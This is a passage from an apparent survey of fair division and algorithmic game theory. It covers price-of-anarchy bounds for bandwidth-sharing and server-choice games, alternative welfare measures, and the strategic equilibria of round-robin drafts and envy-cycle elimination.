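The 4/3 bound is about efficiency. In the worst case, the efficient allocation gives the crowd nothing and selfish play gives them half of the link, so selfish play does better than the utilitarian optimum by the egalitarian measure.

The mechanism is fair in the sense that it charges every player the same price per unit, which Johari and Tsitsiklis describe as a ban on price discrimination. But a common price doesn't guarantee anyone a share. Suppose Alice and Bob each value the link at 1 and Carol values it at 0.4. In equilibrium the price is 0.5, Alice and Bob get half each, and Carol gets nothing. With equal artificial budgets, each of the three would get a third.

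A common price doesn't rule out envy either. If Alice values the link at 1, Bob values it at 0.5 and nobody else bids, Alice gets two-thirds and Bob one-third, at a price of 1/3 for the whole link. Bob pays 0.11 for capacity worth 0.17 to him. He would rather pay 0.22, as Alice does, for her share, which is worth 0.33 to him. He can't get that deal by bidding more, because a higher bid would raise the price.

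### Reducing the loss while keeping a common price

Other researchers had already found a fully efficient mechanism that asks each player for a single number, but it charges different players different prices per unit. Caragiannis, Fotakis and Skoulakis (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Uniform-Price Resource Allocation Mechanisms*, get as close to full efficiency as the designer likes while charging everyone the same price. Each player submits a number $\theta_i$, and the shares and the unit price are

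$$x_i=\frac{\theta_i^{1/\alpha}}{\sum_j\theta_j^{1/\alpha}},\qquad \lambda=\Big(\sum_j\theta_j^{1/\alpha}\Big)^{\alpha},$$

where the designer chooses $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Player $i$ pays $\lambda x_i$. Setting $\alpha=1$ gives Kelly's mechanism. The equilibrium condition becomes

$$v_i'(x_i)=\lambda\Big(1+\alpha\,\frac{x_i}{1-x_i}\Big),$$

so a small $\alpha$ weakens the incentive to hold back. For a player with half of the link, extra capacity effectively costs twice the unit price under Kelly's mechanism, but only 1.1 times the unit price at $\alpha=0.1$. The price of anarchy is exactly $(1+\sqrt\alpha)^2/(1+2\sqrt\alpha)$.

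| $\alpha$ | Alice's share in the worst case | Price of anarchy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (Kelly) | 50% | 1.333 |
| 0.25 | 67% | 1.125 |
| 0.1 | 76% | 1.061 |
| 0.01 | 91% | 1.008 |

The theorem covers a single divisible resource and players who measure value in money. Valuations must be concave and equal zero for a player who gets nothing. Under these conditions an equilibrium exists, and it is unique if valuations are also increasing and differentiable. The paper leaves open what happens when players have limited budgets.

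The designer can't set $\alpha$ to zero. In the limit, the highest bidders split the link equally, as in a first-price auction with ties, and the paper argues that this auction can lose a factor of $n/2$. In its example, each of $n$ players needs only $1/n$ of the link to get a value of 1, but two players bid 1 each and take half each, while the rest bid nothing. This is an equilibrium if each winner pays their full bid, but not if winners pay per unit, as they do for every positive $\alpha$. A third player could then match the bid of 1 and get a third of the link, worth 1, for 1/3.

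The paper also simulates players who learn what to bid through trial and error. In one set of runs, one of ten players values the link at between 0.9 and 1, and the others value it at no more than 0.1. Average welfare is 0.92 with $\alpha=0.1$ and 0.50 with Kelly's mechanism. Kelly's mechanism guarantees three-quarters of the optimum in equilibrium, but 0.50 is only about half of the optimum, so these learners can't have been in equilibrium for the whole run.

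### Choosing a server

An operator can split bandwidth in any proportion, but many computing jobs can't be split across servers. Each player then chooses only which server to use, as in Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou's game, and wants one with as little total load as possible. The designer in that game wants to minimize the load on the busiest server. Chen, Epstein and colleagues keep the same players in *Maximizing the Minimum Load*, but their designer wants the least busy server to have as much work as possible.

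This is egalitarian welfare for the servers. If owners are paid in proportion to the work their servers do, the smallest load determines the income of the worst-off owner. Computer scientists call the task of maximizing the smallest load the Santa Claus problem, with jobs as presents and servers as children. The players don't care how much the owners earn.

Suppose there are two identical servers and four jobs, of sizes 1, 1, 1/2 and 1/2. The best allocation puts one large and one small job on each server, for loads of 1.5 each. But putting both large jobs on one server and both small jobs on the other is also an equilibrium. The loads are then 2 and 1, and a large job that moved would still face a load of 2.

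| Yardstick | Best allocation | Equilibrium | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Smallest load | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Largest load | 1.5 | 2 | 1.33 |
| Largest load divided by smallest | 1 | 2 | 2 |

By each measure, this is the largest loss that a pure equilibrium can cause with two identical servers. For the last measure, the price of anarchy stays at 2 for any larger number of servers. For the smallest load, Chen and colleagues find that it rises slowly as the number of servers grows.

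| Identical servers | Price of anarchy for the smallest load |
| --- | --- |
| 2 or 3 | 1.5 |
| 4 or 5 | 1.625 |
| 6 or 7 | 1.667 |
| Any number | 1.7 |

The loss is limited because players leave crowded servers. If job sizes are scaled so that the smallest load in equilibrium is 1, a player would move to the least busy server whenever the other jobs on their own server added up to more than 1. So in equilibrium, a server with two jobs has a load of at most 2, and one with three jobs has at most 1.5. A server with a single very large job can have a higher load, but removing that server and its job doesn't reduce the worst-case ratio. The average load on the remaining servers is therefore below 2, and the smallest load in any allocation of their jobs can't exceed that average.

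The price can't reach 2. That would require nearly every server to have two jobs of size 1 in equilibrium. In the best allocation, either two servers would then have at most one of these large jobs each, or one server would have none. The small jobs would have a total size of only 1, so the smallest load would be at most 1.5. The worst cases mix pairs of large jobs with groups of smaller ones. To prove the limit of 1.7, Chen and colleagues give each job a weight no greater than its share of its server's load in equilibrium. The weights add up to less than the number of servers, so some server in the best allocation has a total weight below 1. Jobs with a total weight below 1 have a total size of at most 1.7.

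The price of stability is 1. In an optimal allocation, moving a job to the least busy server when the job would benefit never reduces the smallest load. Such moves eventually stop, leaving an equilibrium that is still optimal.

The loss is much larger when players choose at random. In the scheduling game described earlier, with $m$ servers and $m$ jobs of size 1, every player picking a server at random is an equilibrium. The smallest load is 1 if every job lands on a different server and 0 otherwise, so its expected value is $m!/m^m$, and the loss is a factor of $m^m/m!$. This is 2 for two servers, 4.5 for three and about 2,756 for ten. Chen and colleagues prove that 2 is the exact price of anarchy for two servers when players can randomise. These losses depend on measuring the smallest load after the random choices are made. Each owner's *expected* load is 1, the same as in the best allocation,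 so an owner who cares only about average income over many rounds loses nothing.

### Servers with different speeds

If one server is at least twice as fast as another, even pure equilibria can leave a server idle. Suppose two servers have speeds 1 and 2, and there are two jobs of size 2. A server's load is now the total size of its jobs divided by its speed. If both jobs use the fast server, its load is 2. Neither player gains by moving, because the slow server would then also have a load of 2. The price of anarchy is infinite because the slow server gets nothing in this equilibrium, while putting one job on each server would give loads of 2 and 1.

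In *The cost of selfishness for maximizing the minimum load*, Epstein, Kleiman and van Stee give the exact price of anarchy for two servers with a speed ratio $s$ between 1 and 2:

$$\min\left\{\frac{s+2}{(s+1)(2-s)},\ \frac{2}{s(2-s)}\right\}.$$

With two servers, the price of anarchy is 1.5 when their speeds are equal, 2.67 when one is 1.5 times as fast as the other, and 10.5 when it is 1.9 times as fast. With more servers, the price of anarchy also grows in proportion to $1/(2-s)$ as the highest speed ratio, $s$, approaches 2.

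The price of stability is at most 2 when the ratio is no higher than 2, and infinite for any higher ratio. For example, if one server is three times as fast as the other and there are two jobs of size 3, sharing the fast server gives each job a load of 2, while a job alone on the slow server faces a load of 3. Every equilibrium therefore leaves the slow server idle. This hurts only the owner of the slow server. The players as a group lose nothing, because using both servers would slow one job down by as much as it would speed up the other.

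### The geometric mean of players' costs

Bilò, Monaco and colleagues (2020), in *Nash Social Welfare in Selfish and Online Load Balancing*, instead measure how long the players themselves wait, using the geometric mean of their waiting times. A lower mean is better, so the loss is the equilibrium mean divided by the lowest possible mean. If a server's delay is proportional to its load, the price of anarchy is 2. If the delay is a polynomial of degree $p$ in the load, it is $2^p$.

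The bound of 2 has the same origin as the bounds of 2 for the Fisher market and Trading Post. Take players with jobs of equal size, and suppose server $j$ has $o_j$ of them in the best allocation and $k_j$ in equilibrium. Any player who belongs on server $j$ in the best allocation could move there from their equilibrium server, and would then share it with at most $k_j+o_j$ players, including themselves. Their equilibrium cost is therefore at most

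$$1+\frac{k_j}{o_j}$$

times their cost in the best allocation. The average of this factor over all players is at most 2, because the numbers $k_j$ add up to no more than the number of players. A geometric mean never exceeds the ordinary average, so the loss is at most 2. For a polynomial of degree $p$, the factor is raised to the power $p$, which gives $2^p$.

The table compares these results with earlier ones for the sum of costs. "Tiny players" are so numerous that no single one affects the delay, like cars on a motorway.

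| Highest power of the load | Geometric mean, equal-sized jobs | Sum, equal-sized jobs | Geometric mean, tiny players | Sum, tiny players |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 2.5 | 1.44 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 4 | 9.58 | 2.09 | 1.63 |
| 3 | 8 | 41.5 | 3.02 | 1.90 |

A classic traffic example produces the two figures for tiny players in the first row. One road always takes an hour. On the other, the time in hours equals the fraction of drivers who use it. In equilibrium, everyone takes the second road and needs an hour. The total time is lowest when half the drivers use each road, for an average of 0.75 hours. The geometric mean is lowest, at 0.69 hours, when $1/e$ of the drivers, about 37%, use the second road. The loss measured by the geometric mean is therefore $e^{1/e}$, or 1.445, the same as in the worst known Fisher market.

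This example also shows a weakness of the measure. Bilò and colleagues describe the geometric mean as a compromise between equity and efficiency, whether the aim is to maximise or to minimise it, but this is true only of values, not of costs. In the traffic example, a very fast trip for 37% of drivers scores better under the measure than a moderately fast one for half of them, and the rest need an hour either way. Costs of 1 and 4 have the same geometric mean as costs of 2 and 2, although both the sum and the largest cost are lower for the equal split. For costs, the geometric mean gives less weight to the worst-off than the sum does. Its advantage is that measuring one player's costs in different units doesn't affect the ratio.

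### When the measure changes but the game does not

The way we represent players' costs can change the price of anarchy without changing anyone's behaviour. Shilov, He and colleagues (2025), in *Invariant Price of Anarchy*, consider travellers who must all use the same access road before they choose a route. The road adds the same delay to every route, so the equilibrium doesn't change. But if it adds an hour to every trip in the traffic example, the loss in the sum of costs falls from 1.33 to $2/1.75=1.14$, and the loss in the geometric mean falls from 1.44 to 1.16. Counting more of this shared delay brings both ratios closer to 1, which can make selfish routing look almost harmless.

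The paper proposes measuring *savings* instead. Each player has a reservation cost, the most they would bear before staying at home, and their saving is the reservation cost minus their actual cost. An extra hour for everyone raises both costs by the same amount, so the savings don't change. The *invariant price of anarchy* is the best possible welfare, measured in savings, divided by the welfare of the worst equilibrium. The geometric mean also favors equality again when applied to savings, because larger savings are better.

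The result now depends on the reservation cost, which is hard to observe. In the traffic example, the loss in total savings is a factor of 1.25 if drivers would stay at home rather than travel for more than two hours, but only 1.03 if their limit is ten hours.

Measuring savings corrects for arbitrary starting points but not for arbitrary units. Multiplying all of one player's payoffs by 3 leaves that player's choices unchanged, even between gambles. *Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness* (Shilov, Nax and Bolognani, 2026) gives an example in which this raises the utilitarian price of anarchy from 3/2 to 13/8. The same figures arise in a prisoner's dilemma where two players get 3 each if both cooperate and 2 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and the other player gets 1. Both players defect in the only equilibrium, so the price of anarchy is $6/4$. If the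 first player's payoffs are tripled, the equilibrium sum is 8 and the best sum is 13, reached when only the first player defects. On either scale, the product of the payoffs is 9/4 times as high under cooperation as in equilibrium, so the geometric mean is 1.5 times as high.

The right measure therefore depends on which comparisons between people are meaningful.

| Change to the players' payoffs | Does it alter the utilitarian or egalitarian ratio? | Does it alter the Nash ratio? |
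| --- | --- | --- |
| Multiply everyone's by the same number | No | No |
| Add a constant to a player's | Yes, unless measured from a baseline | Yes, unless measured from a baseline |
| Multiply one player's by a number | Yes | No |

If players' utilities are measured in a common unit, such as money in Kelly's mechanism, a designer can justify using their sum, their minimum or a measure in between. Both papers conclude that without a common unit, only Nash welfare, measured from a baseline and possibly weighting players differently, gives a consistent ranking. In fair division the natural baseline is getting nothing, so the Nash ratios for the Fisher market and Trading Post are already based on a consistent ranking.

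The choice can reverse a policy conclusion. In an example from the 2025 paper, two travellers each pick one of three links, and the planner can charge a toll of 4 on the congested link.

| Measure of welfare | Loss without the toll | Loss with the toll |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sum of savings | 1.055 | 1.086 |
| Product of savings | 1.134 | 1.057 |
| Smallest saving | 1.143 | 1.143 |

The toll increases the loss under the first measure, reduces it under the second and makes no difference under the third. The paper also simulates 14,178 trips by business travellers, commuters and leisure travellers on a simplified road network of Zurich. Tripling a very small toll reduces the loss substantially if the planner adds up savings, but not under the other two measures. No toll in the range tested is better for the worst-off group than having no toll.

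The 2026 paper also adapts the standard technique for proving bounds on the price of anarchy, so that the bounds don't depend on the units used to measure each player's value. The adapted technique uses the value each player would get by switching to their part in the best outcome while the others' actions stayed the same. If the geometric mean of these values is always at least $1/\Lambda$ of the best possible Nash welfare, the price of anarchy is at most $\Lambda$. The bound also covers *coarse correlated equilibria*, patterns of play in which no player would do better on average by committing in advance to a single action. Many simple learning rules lead to such patterns. If each player's value is inversely proportional to the load on their server, $\Lambda$ is 2.

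This limit holds even when players choose at random, because the paper applies Nash welfare to the players' expected values. Suppose ten players with equal jobs each pick one of ten servers at random. Each can expect about 65% of the value of having a server to themselves, so Nash welfare falls by a factor of 1.54. If fairness is measured instead by the expected smallest load on any server, it falls by a factor of about 2,756.

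## Round-robin: taking turns to pick indivisible goods

People dividing objects that can't be split often take turns picking when they don't want to use money. Chernulich and Yenmez (2026), in *Who Picks First?*, mention heirs dividing a parent's paintings and fans sharing a season ticket. American sports leagues use a similar method to assign new players to teams, and Harvard Business School has used one to assign places on courses.

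In *round-robin*, the players pick one good at a time in a fixed order and repeat that order until nothing is left. If everyone always takes their favourite remaining good and valuations are additive, the result is EF1. Suppose Alice picks before Bob. She doesn't envy him, because each time he picks, she has just taken something she likes at least as much. Bob likes his first pick at least as much as Alice's second, his second at least as much as her third, and so on. So if he envies her, removing her first pick from her bundle ends the envy.

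### Leaving the favourite for later

*Equilibria of Round-Robin* (Goldberg, Hollender and Tyrovolas, 2026) gives a small example of a player gaining by picking dishonestly. Alice and Bob share three goods, and Alice picks first and last.

| | Desk | Clock | Vase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alice | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Bob | 1 | 3 | 2 |

If both are honest, Alice takes the desk, Bob takes the clock and Alice gets the vase, for a value of 4. But Bob doesn't want the desk much, so Alice can leave it for later. If she takes the clock first, Bob takes the vase and she still gets the desk. Her value rises to 5, and his falls from 3 to 2. The allocation is still EF1, because without the clock, Alice's share is worth only 1 to Bob.

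According to Goldberg and colleagues, the Seattle Seahawks used this tactic to draft Russell Wilson, one of their most successful players. The team spent early picks on more popular players and took him later.

Sports teams pick live and see every earlier pick. At Harvard Business School, students instead submitted a ranking of all the courses, and the school ran the draft for them. This difference affects which outcomes are equilibria. With submitted rankings, the outcome in which Alice gets 5 is an equilibrium. The honest outcome is also an equilibrium when both players rank the desk first, the clock second and the vase third, because if Alice took the clock first, Bob's ranking would give him the desk. Bob's threat to take the desk isn't credible in live picking, because he would prefer the vase once Alice had taken the clock. The only subgame-perfect outcome therefore gives Alice 5.

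### A bluff that restores the honest outcome

Aziz, Goldberg and Walsh (2017), in *Equilibria in Sequential Allocation*, show that the same bluff works for any number of players who submit rankings. Every player ranks the goods in the order in which they would be taken if everyone picked honestly. The players then get the same goods as under honest play, and nobody can gain by deviating.

The proof starts with players who value each good more than all the goods they like less combined. Such a player always picks their favourite remaining good, because here the next player would otherwise take it. The result extends to all additive valuations because the other players rank the goods identically, so a player in effect faces a single opponent with several turns. Against a single opponent, a player's best possible bundle depends only on how that player ranks the goods, not on the exact values.

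Since honest play is EF1, round-robin with submitted rankings always has an EF1 equilibrium. However, the players need to know each other's tastes to find it, and trial and error may not lead them to any equilibrium. Aziz and colleagues give an example in which two players repeatedly change their rankings to get better bundles and end up cycling through the same rankings.

### A theorem and its correction

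*Allocating Indivisible Goods to Strategic Agents* made a much stronger claim, now known to be false, that with submitted rankings *every* pure equilibrium is EF1. The claim appeared in 2021 and again in the 2024 journal version, and later papers repeated it, including the one by Goldberg and colleagues. In October 2026, five of the six original authors and Haris Aziz gave a counterexample with three players and eight goods in *Revisiting the Fairness of Pure Nash Equilibria of Round-Robin* (Amanatidis, Aziz and colleagues, 2026).

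Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol pick in that order. The goods are three paintings, three rugs and two lamps. Bob values each painting at 8, each rug at 5 and each lamp at 2. Alice and Carol value every good at 1. They submit these rankings:

| Player | Submitted ranking, from first to last |
| --- | --- |
| Alice | Paintings 1, 2, 3; rugs 1, 2, 3; lamps 1, 2 |
| Bob | Rugs 1, 2, 3; paintings 1, 2, 3; lamps 1, 2 |
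| Carol | Lamp 1; rugs 1, 2; lamp 2; rug 3; paintings 1, 2, 3 |

Alice gets the paintings, Bob gets the rugs and Carol gets the lamps. Bob values his share at 15 and Alice's at 24. Removing any one painting still leaves Alice's share worth 16 to Bob, so the allocation isn't EF1.

It is nevertheless an equilibrium. Alice always gets three goods and Carol two, and they don't care which. Bob would like a painting, but Alice takes the first one before his first turn and another in each later round. He can therefore get at most one, and only on his first or second turn. If he takes a painting on one of those turns and a rug on the other, two rugs and a lamp remain. Carol and Alice take the rugs, and Bob gets the lamp, for a total of $8+5+2=15$, which is no better than three rugs.

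An honest ranking would also give Bob 15, so he has no selfish reason to prefer it, but Alice would then get two paintings and a rug, and the allocation would be EF1. The example doesn't depend on this tie. If Bob valued each rug at 5.1, three rugs would be worth 15.3 to him and the alternative only 15.1, so he would strictly prefer the allocation that violates EF1.

The original proof was meant to show that a player who picks first and plays a best response envies nobody. It replaced this player with an imaginary double who picks honestly, gets the same goods and values every player's share as the original player does. In the counterexample, Bob picks first once Alice has taken a painting, but no such double exists for him. An honest player who took rugs on the first two turns, with a painting still available each time, would have to value those two rugs at 8 or more each, but all three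 rugs together must be worth only 15. The proof built the double in steps, by shifting value between the player's own goods. It assumed that the player was still choosing a best response after each shift, which was guaranteed only for the original values.

### What selfish players can still count on

Although Bob envies Alice, his share is worth more than a third of his total value of 43. Equilibria of round-robin aren't always proportional, but they are always PROP1. To see why, let $V$ be Bob's value for all the goods and $h$ his value for the best good that someone takes before his first turn. At most $n-1$ goods go before then, and his ranking has no effect on which ones. From that point on he picks first, so an honest ranking would give him at least $1/n$ of the value of what is left. In equilibrium he must do at least as well, so his value is at least

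$$\frac{V-(n-1)h}{n}.$$

Adding the good worth $h$ brings Bob's total to at least $(V+h)/n$, which is more than a proportional share. If Bob picks first, he gets a proportional share without an added good.

For two players, the same argument proves EF1. The first player gets at least half of the total value, and the second gets at least half of what remains after the first pick. With three or more players, a proportional share doesn't rule out envy towards one particular player. In the counterexample, Carol's share is worth only 4 to Bob, so Alice's can be worth 24 to him.

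Amanatidis and colleagues also prove that every pure equilibrium is 1/2-EF1. They consider what would happen if Bob changed his ranking to put all of Alice's goods first, in order of their value to him. This could change what everyone else picks, so they compare the new run with the old one, turn by turn. They track the value to Bob of the goods Alice has received so far in the old run, plus an allowance for goods picked earlier in the new run than in the old one.

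Only Bob's and Alice's turns can increase this account. On Bob's turn, it rises by at most the value of the good he takes from Alice's old share. On Alice's turn, it rises by at most the value of the last such good he took, because he takes the best ones first. If he hasn't taken any yet, it rises by at most $h$, which now stands for the value of the best good in her old share. The account therefore counts each good that Bob takes at most twice, and $h$ at most once. At the end, it equals his value for Alice's whole share. The new ranking can't give Bob more than he gets in equilibrium, so

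$$v_{\text{Bob}}(\text{Alice's share})\le h+2\,v_{\text{Bob}}(\text{Bob's share}).$$

If we remove Alice's best good, Bob's own share is worth at least half of what remains.

Amanatidis, Birmpas and colleagues (2023), in *Round-Robin Beyond Additive Agents*, had already proved this guarantee for round-robin, and for a wider class of valuations. The guarantee weakens only gradually if players are slightly off equilibrium. For example, if everyone gets at least 90% of the value of their best response, the allocation is at least 0.45-EF1. However, *Envy Cycle Elimination with Strategic Agents* shows that another EF1 procedure can lose its guarantee completely with four or more players.

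### Equilibria with more envy

The counterexample only just violates EF1, since Bob has 15/16 of the value he needs. Amanatidis and colleagues also construct larger examples in which this fraction falls towards 2/3.

In the smallest one, five players share 20 goods, and each gets four. Bob gets four rugs that he values at 2 each, and Alice, who picks before him, gets four paintings that he values at 3 each. The remaining goods are worthless to him. He values his own share at 8 and Alice's at 9 after removing a painting, so the allocation is 8/9-EF1. Every other player values all goods equally and has no reason to change their ranking.

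Bob can't gain by taking paintings, because the other players would take rugs that he passes up. Carol would take the first rug in round one if he left it, and another player would take the second in round two. Suppose Bob takes a painting in each of the first two rounds and so loses both rugs. Alice then runs out of paintings after round two and takes a rug in round three, which leaves Bob with only one rug. He has gained two paintings worth 3 each and lost three rugs worth 2 each, so his total is still 8.

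| Players | Goods | Bob's value as a fraction of what EF1 requires |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 20 | 0.889 |
| 11 | 110 | 0.741 |
| 51 | 2,550 | 0.680 |

The best guarantee for all pure equilibria is therefore between 1/2-EF1 and 2/3-EF1. For two players it is exact EF1, but for any larger fixed number of players it is an open question.

### Fair up to one good, but with no limit on the welfare loss

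These guarantees don't limit the price of anarchy. In the earlier example of the violin and the desk, an EF1 allocation left Alice with nothing she valued. Under round-robin, this is the only equilibrium allocation if Bob picks first and likes the violin slightly more than the desk. The egalitarian and Nash prices of both anarchy and stability are therefore infinite.

Round-robin doesn't account for how strongly players want a good, so a player with a slight preference can take something that is worth everything to someone else. Honest picking gives the same result, so selfish play isn't the cause.

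### Changing the order of picks

Repeating the same order in every round gives early pickers a lasting advantage. Chernulich and Yenmez compare three picking orders for three fans who share tickets to seven games. All three fans rank the games the same way, from 1 (best) to 7 (worst).

| Draft | Order of picks | Alice | Bob | Carol |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Round-robin | ABC, ABC, A | 1, 4, 7 | 2, 5 | 3, 6 |
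| Snake | ABC, CBA, A | 1, 6, 7 | 2, 5 | 3, 4 |
| Block-snake | ABC, BAC, C | 1, 5 | 2, 4 | 3, 6, 7 |

In the first two drafts, Alice picks first and gets the extra ticket. In the block-snake, Carol gets the extra ticket but picks last in every full round, while Alice and Bob take turns going first. Alice and Bob each prefer their two tickets, game by game, to Carol's best two.

All three drafts are *balanced*, meaning that everyone picks once in each full round. Amanatidis and colleagues prove that PROP1 and 1/2-EF1 hold in every pure equilibrium of any balanced draft with submitted rankings. Their proof of PROP1 can't use the honest deviation above, because a player who ranks honestly could lose some very valuable goods when the order changes between rounds. Instead, the player first secures the goods from their equilibrium share that they value more than anything they miss out on, then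 picks honestly.

Changing the picking order removes the incentive to manipulate only in very small cases. With three goods, the order Bob, Alice, Alice is EF1 and gives neither player a reason to lie, because Alice takes both her goods in a row. Chernulich and Yenmez prove that once at least two players get more than one good each, every EF1 draft is open to manipulation. They use a strict version of EF1, which must hold for all additive values that fit the players' rankings. In some cases, lying gets a player a bundle that is better when compared good by good, like Alice's in the desk example.

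### Picking live

In some instances of live picking, every equilibrium violates EF1. Goldberg and colleagues found an example with three players and nine goods through a computer search of all possible lines of play. Its only subgame-perfect allocation violates EF1. The table compares this allocation with the one from honest picking.

| | Alice's value | Bob's value | Carol's value | Alice's share without its best good, to Carol |
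| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honest picking | 42 | 14 | 25 | 23 |
| Equilibrium | 40 | 12 | 26 | 27 |

Carol is the only player who does better than under honest picking, and also the only one for whom EF1 fails. Alice's equilibrium share is worth less to her than her share under honest picking, but more to Carol. Carol values the nine goods at 76 in total, so she has more than a proportional share, as does the envious player in the counterexample for submitted rankings. Nash welfare is lower than under honest picking by a factor of 1.06.

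When players pick live, every subgame-perfect equilibrium is still PROP1, and with two players it is also EF1. The proofs are the same as for submitted rankings, because a player can still pick honestly whatever the others do. The proof of 1/2-EF1 doesn't carry over, because it assumes that the others' rankings stay fixed when one player deviates, and in live picking the others can react.

Live picking can also let one player determine how much another gets without losing any value themselves. In another example from the paper, three players share six goods, and each values the full set at 63.

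| Alice's first pick | Alice's value | Bob's value | Carol's value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Her favourite good | 40 | 34 | 33 |
| Her third favourite | 40 | 40 | 17 |

Both outcomes are subgame-perfect. The first has the highest possible egalitarian welfare, while the second's is lower by a factor of 1.94. Alice has no selfish reason to prefer either one, and Goldberg and colleagues note that Carol would want to pay her to choose the first. *Competitive Equilibrium For Almost All Incomes* (2017) adds that with three or more strategic players, the outcome may not be Pareto optimal, and a player can do worse by picking earlier.

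These results assume that players can work out an equilibrium, which may be unrealistic. For two players with additive valuations, a fast method has existed since 1971. When the number of players can grow with the number of goods, finding an equilibrium is *PSPACE-hard*, meaning at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. For a fixed number of players above two with additive valuations, the difficulty is unknown.

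Goldberg and colleagues prove that finding the equilibrium is PSPACE-hard even with two players, if one of them has diminishing returns, as a sports team does when it drafts a second goalkeeper. They turn a logical formula into a draft in which the players take turns setting its variables to true or false by picking goods. One player's value for the last good depends on whether these choices make the formula true. Finding the equilibrium therefore means working out which player can win the contest over the formula, which is a standard PSPACE-hard problem.

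### Why truthful procedures are not a way out

Truthfulness and fairness are hard to combine for indivisible goods, even with two players. In *Truthful Allocation Mechanisms Without Payments*, Amanatidis, Birmpas and colleagues (2017) prove that with five or more goods, no deterministic truthful procedure that allocates every good is always EF1.

The proof uses the concept of *control*. A player controls a set of goods if some report guarantees them the whole set, whatever the other player reports. Under a truthful procedure, every good has a player who controls it. But if one player controls two goods and both players want those two far more than anything else, the player who controls them gets both. The other player would still envy them if either good were removed, so an EF1 procedure can't let anyone control two goods.

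This leaves only very simple procedures. For example, with five goods, Alice might choose one of the first three and leave the other two to Bob, while Bob chooses one of the last two and leaves the other to Alice. Suppose Alice values every good at 1 except the one Bob leaves her, which she values at 0. Her share is then worth 1 to her, while Bob's is worth 3 to her, and still 2 after removing a good. The other ways of splitting five goods fail too.

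Bu and Tao (2024), in *Truthful and Almost Envy-Free Mechanism of Allocating Indivisible Goods*, show that every deterministic truthful procedure sometimes leaves envy, no matter what fixed number of goods is added to one bundle or removed from the other. *On Truthful Mechanisms without Pareto-efficiency* (2024) points out that an impossibility for two players doesn't immediately imply one for larger groups. But under mild extra conditions, the only truthful procedures for larger groups let each player in turn take a set number of goods all at once, which can be very unfair to those who go last.

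Randomisation makes truthfulness and EF1 compatible for two players. The goods can always be split into two bundles so that the allocation is EF1 whichever bundle each player gets, and a coin toss can then assign the bundles. As with randomly assigned shares of cake, lying can't change a player's expected value. For three players, Bu and Tao give a truthful procedure with a weaker guarantee, that any envy disappears if the envious player gains one good and the envied player loses one.

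The coin toss can waste as much value with indivisible goods as with cake. If the two halves in the running example are indivisible goods, Alice and Bob again expect only 0.5 each from the coin toss, whereas every equilibrium of round-robin gives each of them 0.9.

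## Envy-cycle elimination: a fair procedure whose guarantee can vanish

The proof that honest round-robin is EF1 assumes additive valuations, so it doesn't cover an heir who wants both of a pair of candlesticks or neither. Lipton, Markakis and colleagues introduced a more general procedure in *On Approximately Fair Allocations of Indivisible Goods* (2004). It produces an EF1 allocation for any valuations in which an extra good never makes a bundle worse, as Suksompong points out in *On the Complexity of Envy Cycle Elimination* (2026).

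### Giving goods to people nobody envies

The procedure hands out one good at a time and maintains an *envy graph*, which has a link from one player to another whenever the first prefers the second's current bundle to their own. Each new good goes to a player nobody envies. If the links form a cycle, everyone in the cycle takes the bundle of the next player in it, whom they envy.

Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol share four goods. The procedure allocates the goods in the order the table lists them, giving each one to a player nobody envies. If there are several such players, it chooses the first alphabetically.

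| | Lamp | Rug | Mirror | Clock |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alice | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Bob | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Carol | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

1. Nobody has anything yet, so Alice gets the lamp. Bob and Carol now envy her.
2. Bob gets the rug. He would rather have the lamp and Alice would rather have the rug, so they swap.
3. Carol envies both of the others and nobody envies her, so she gets the mirror.
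4. Carol still envies Alice for the rug, so Alice can't get the clock. It goes to Bob.

Carol ends up envying both of the others, but she wouldn't envy Alice without the rug or Bob without the clock.

The result is always EF1 because a bundle grows only while nobody envies its holder. Before the last good was added to a bundle, everyone liked their own bundle at least as much as that one. Since then, nobody's own bundle has become less valuable to them, because players in a cycle move only to bundles they prefer. Removing that last good therefore ends any envy of the bundle. The procedure also never gets stuck. If everyone were envied, following the envy links backwards would lead to a cycle, and each rotation reduces the number of links, so the rotations must end with someone unenvied.

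The procedure can waste a lot of value even when players are honest. Suppose Alice values only a piano, at 1, while Bob values a lamp and a rug at 0.5 each. If Alice gets the lamp and Bob the rug, neither envies the other, so the procedure may give the piano to Bob. Alice then has 0 and Bob 0.5, although both could have had 1. Celine and Suksompong (2026), in *Optimizing the Envy Cycle Elimination Algorithm*, extend this example to $n$ players and show that utilitarian welfare can fall by a factor of $n^2$, while the egalitarian loss is unbounded. If the procedure always chooses the available player and good with the highest value, the utilitarian loss grows only in proportion to $n$, but the egalitarian loss is still unbounded with three or more players. Because these losses occur under honest play, the effect of strategy is easier to see in what happens to EF1.

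### Pretending to envy

The procedure uses only reported values, so a player can create or remove links by lying. Tao and Yang (2023), in *Fair and Almost Truthful Mechanisms for Additive Valuations and Beyond*, show how much a player can gain this way. Suppose Bob values a cup and a saucer at 0.01 each and a painting at 1, and Alice wants none of them. If both are honest, Alice gets the cup and Bob gets the saucer. Bob no longer envies her, so the painting goes to Alice, who is first in the order. If Bob instead claims to want only the cup, he still appears to envy Alice after getting the saucer, so he gets the painting too. His value rises from 0.01 to 1.01, and the factor by which it rises grows without limit as his values for the cup and saucer shrink toward zero. In round-robin, a player with additive valuations can at most double their value by lying.

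Letting players choose their own goods doesn't solve the problem. In another of Tao and Yang's examples, three players share four goods.

| | Guitar | Drum | Flute | Harp |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alice | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Bob | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Carol | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If all three are honest, Alice takes the guitar, Bob the harp and Carol the drum. Bob then gets the flute, for a total value of 0.01. But suppose Bob claims that the drum is his second choice. He takes it, Carol takes the flute, and Bob gets the harp as well. Alice values the drum and harp at 1.2 together, so she envies him. He envies her too, so the procedure swaps their bundles, giving Bob the guitar in exchange for two goods he didn't want.

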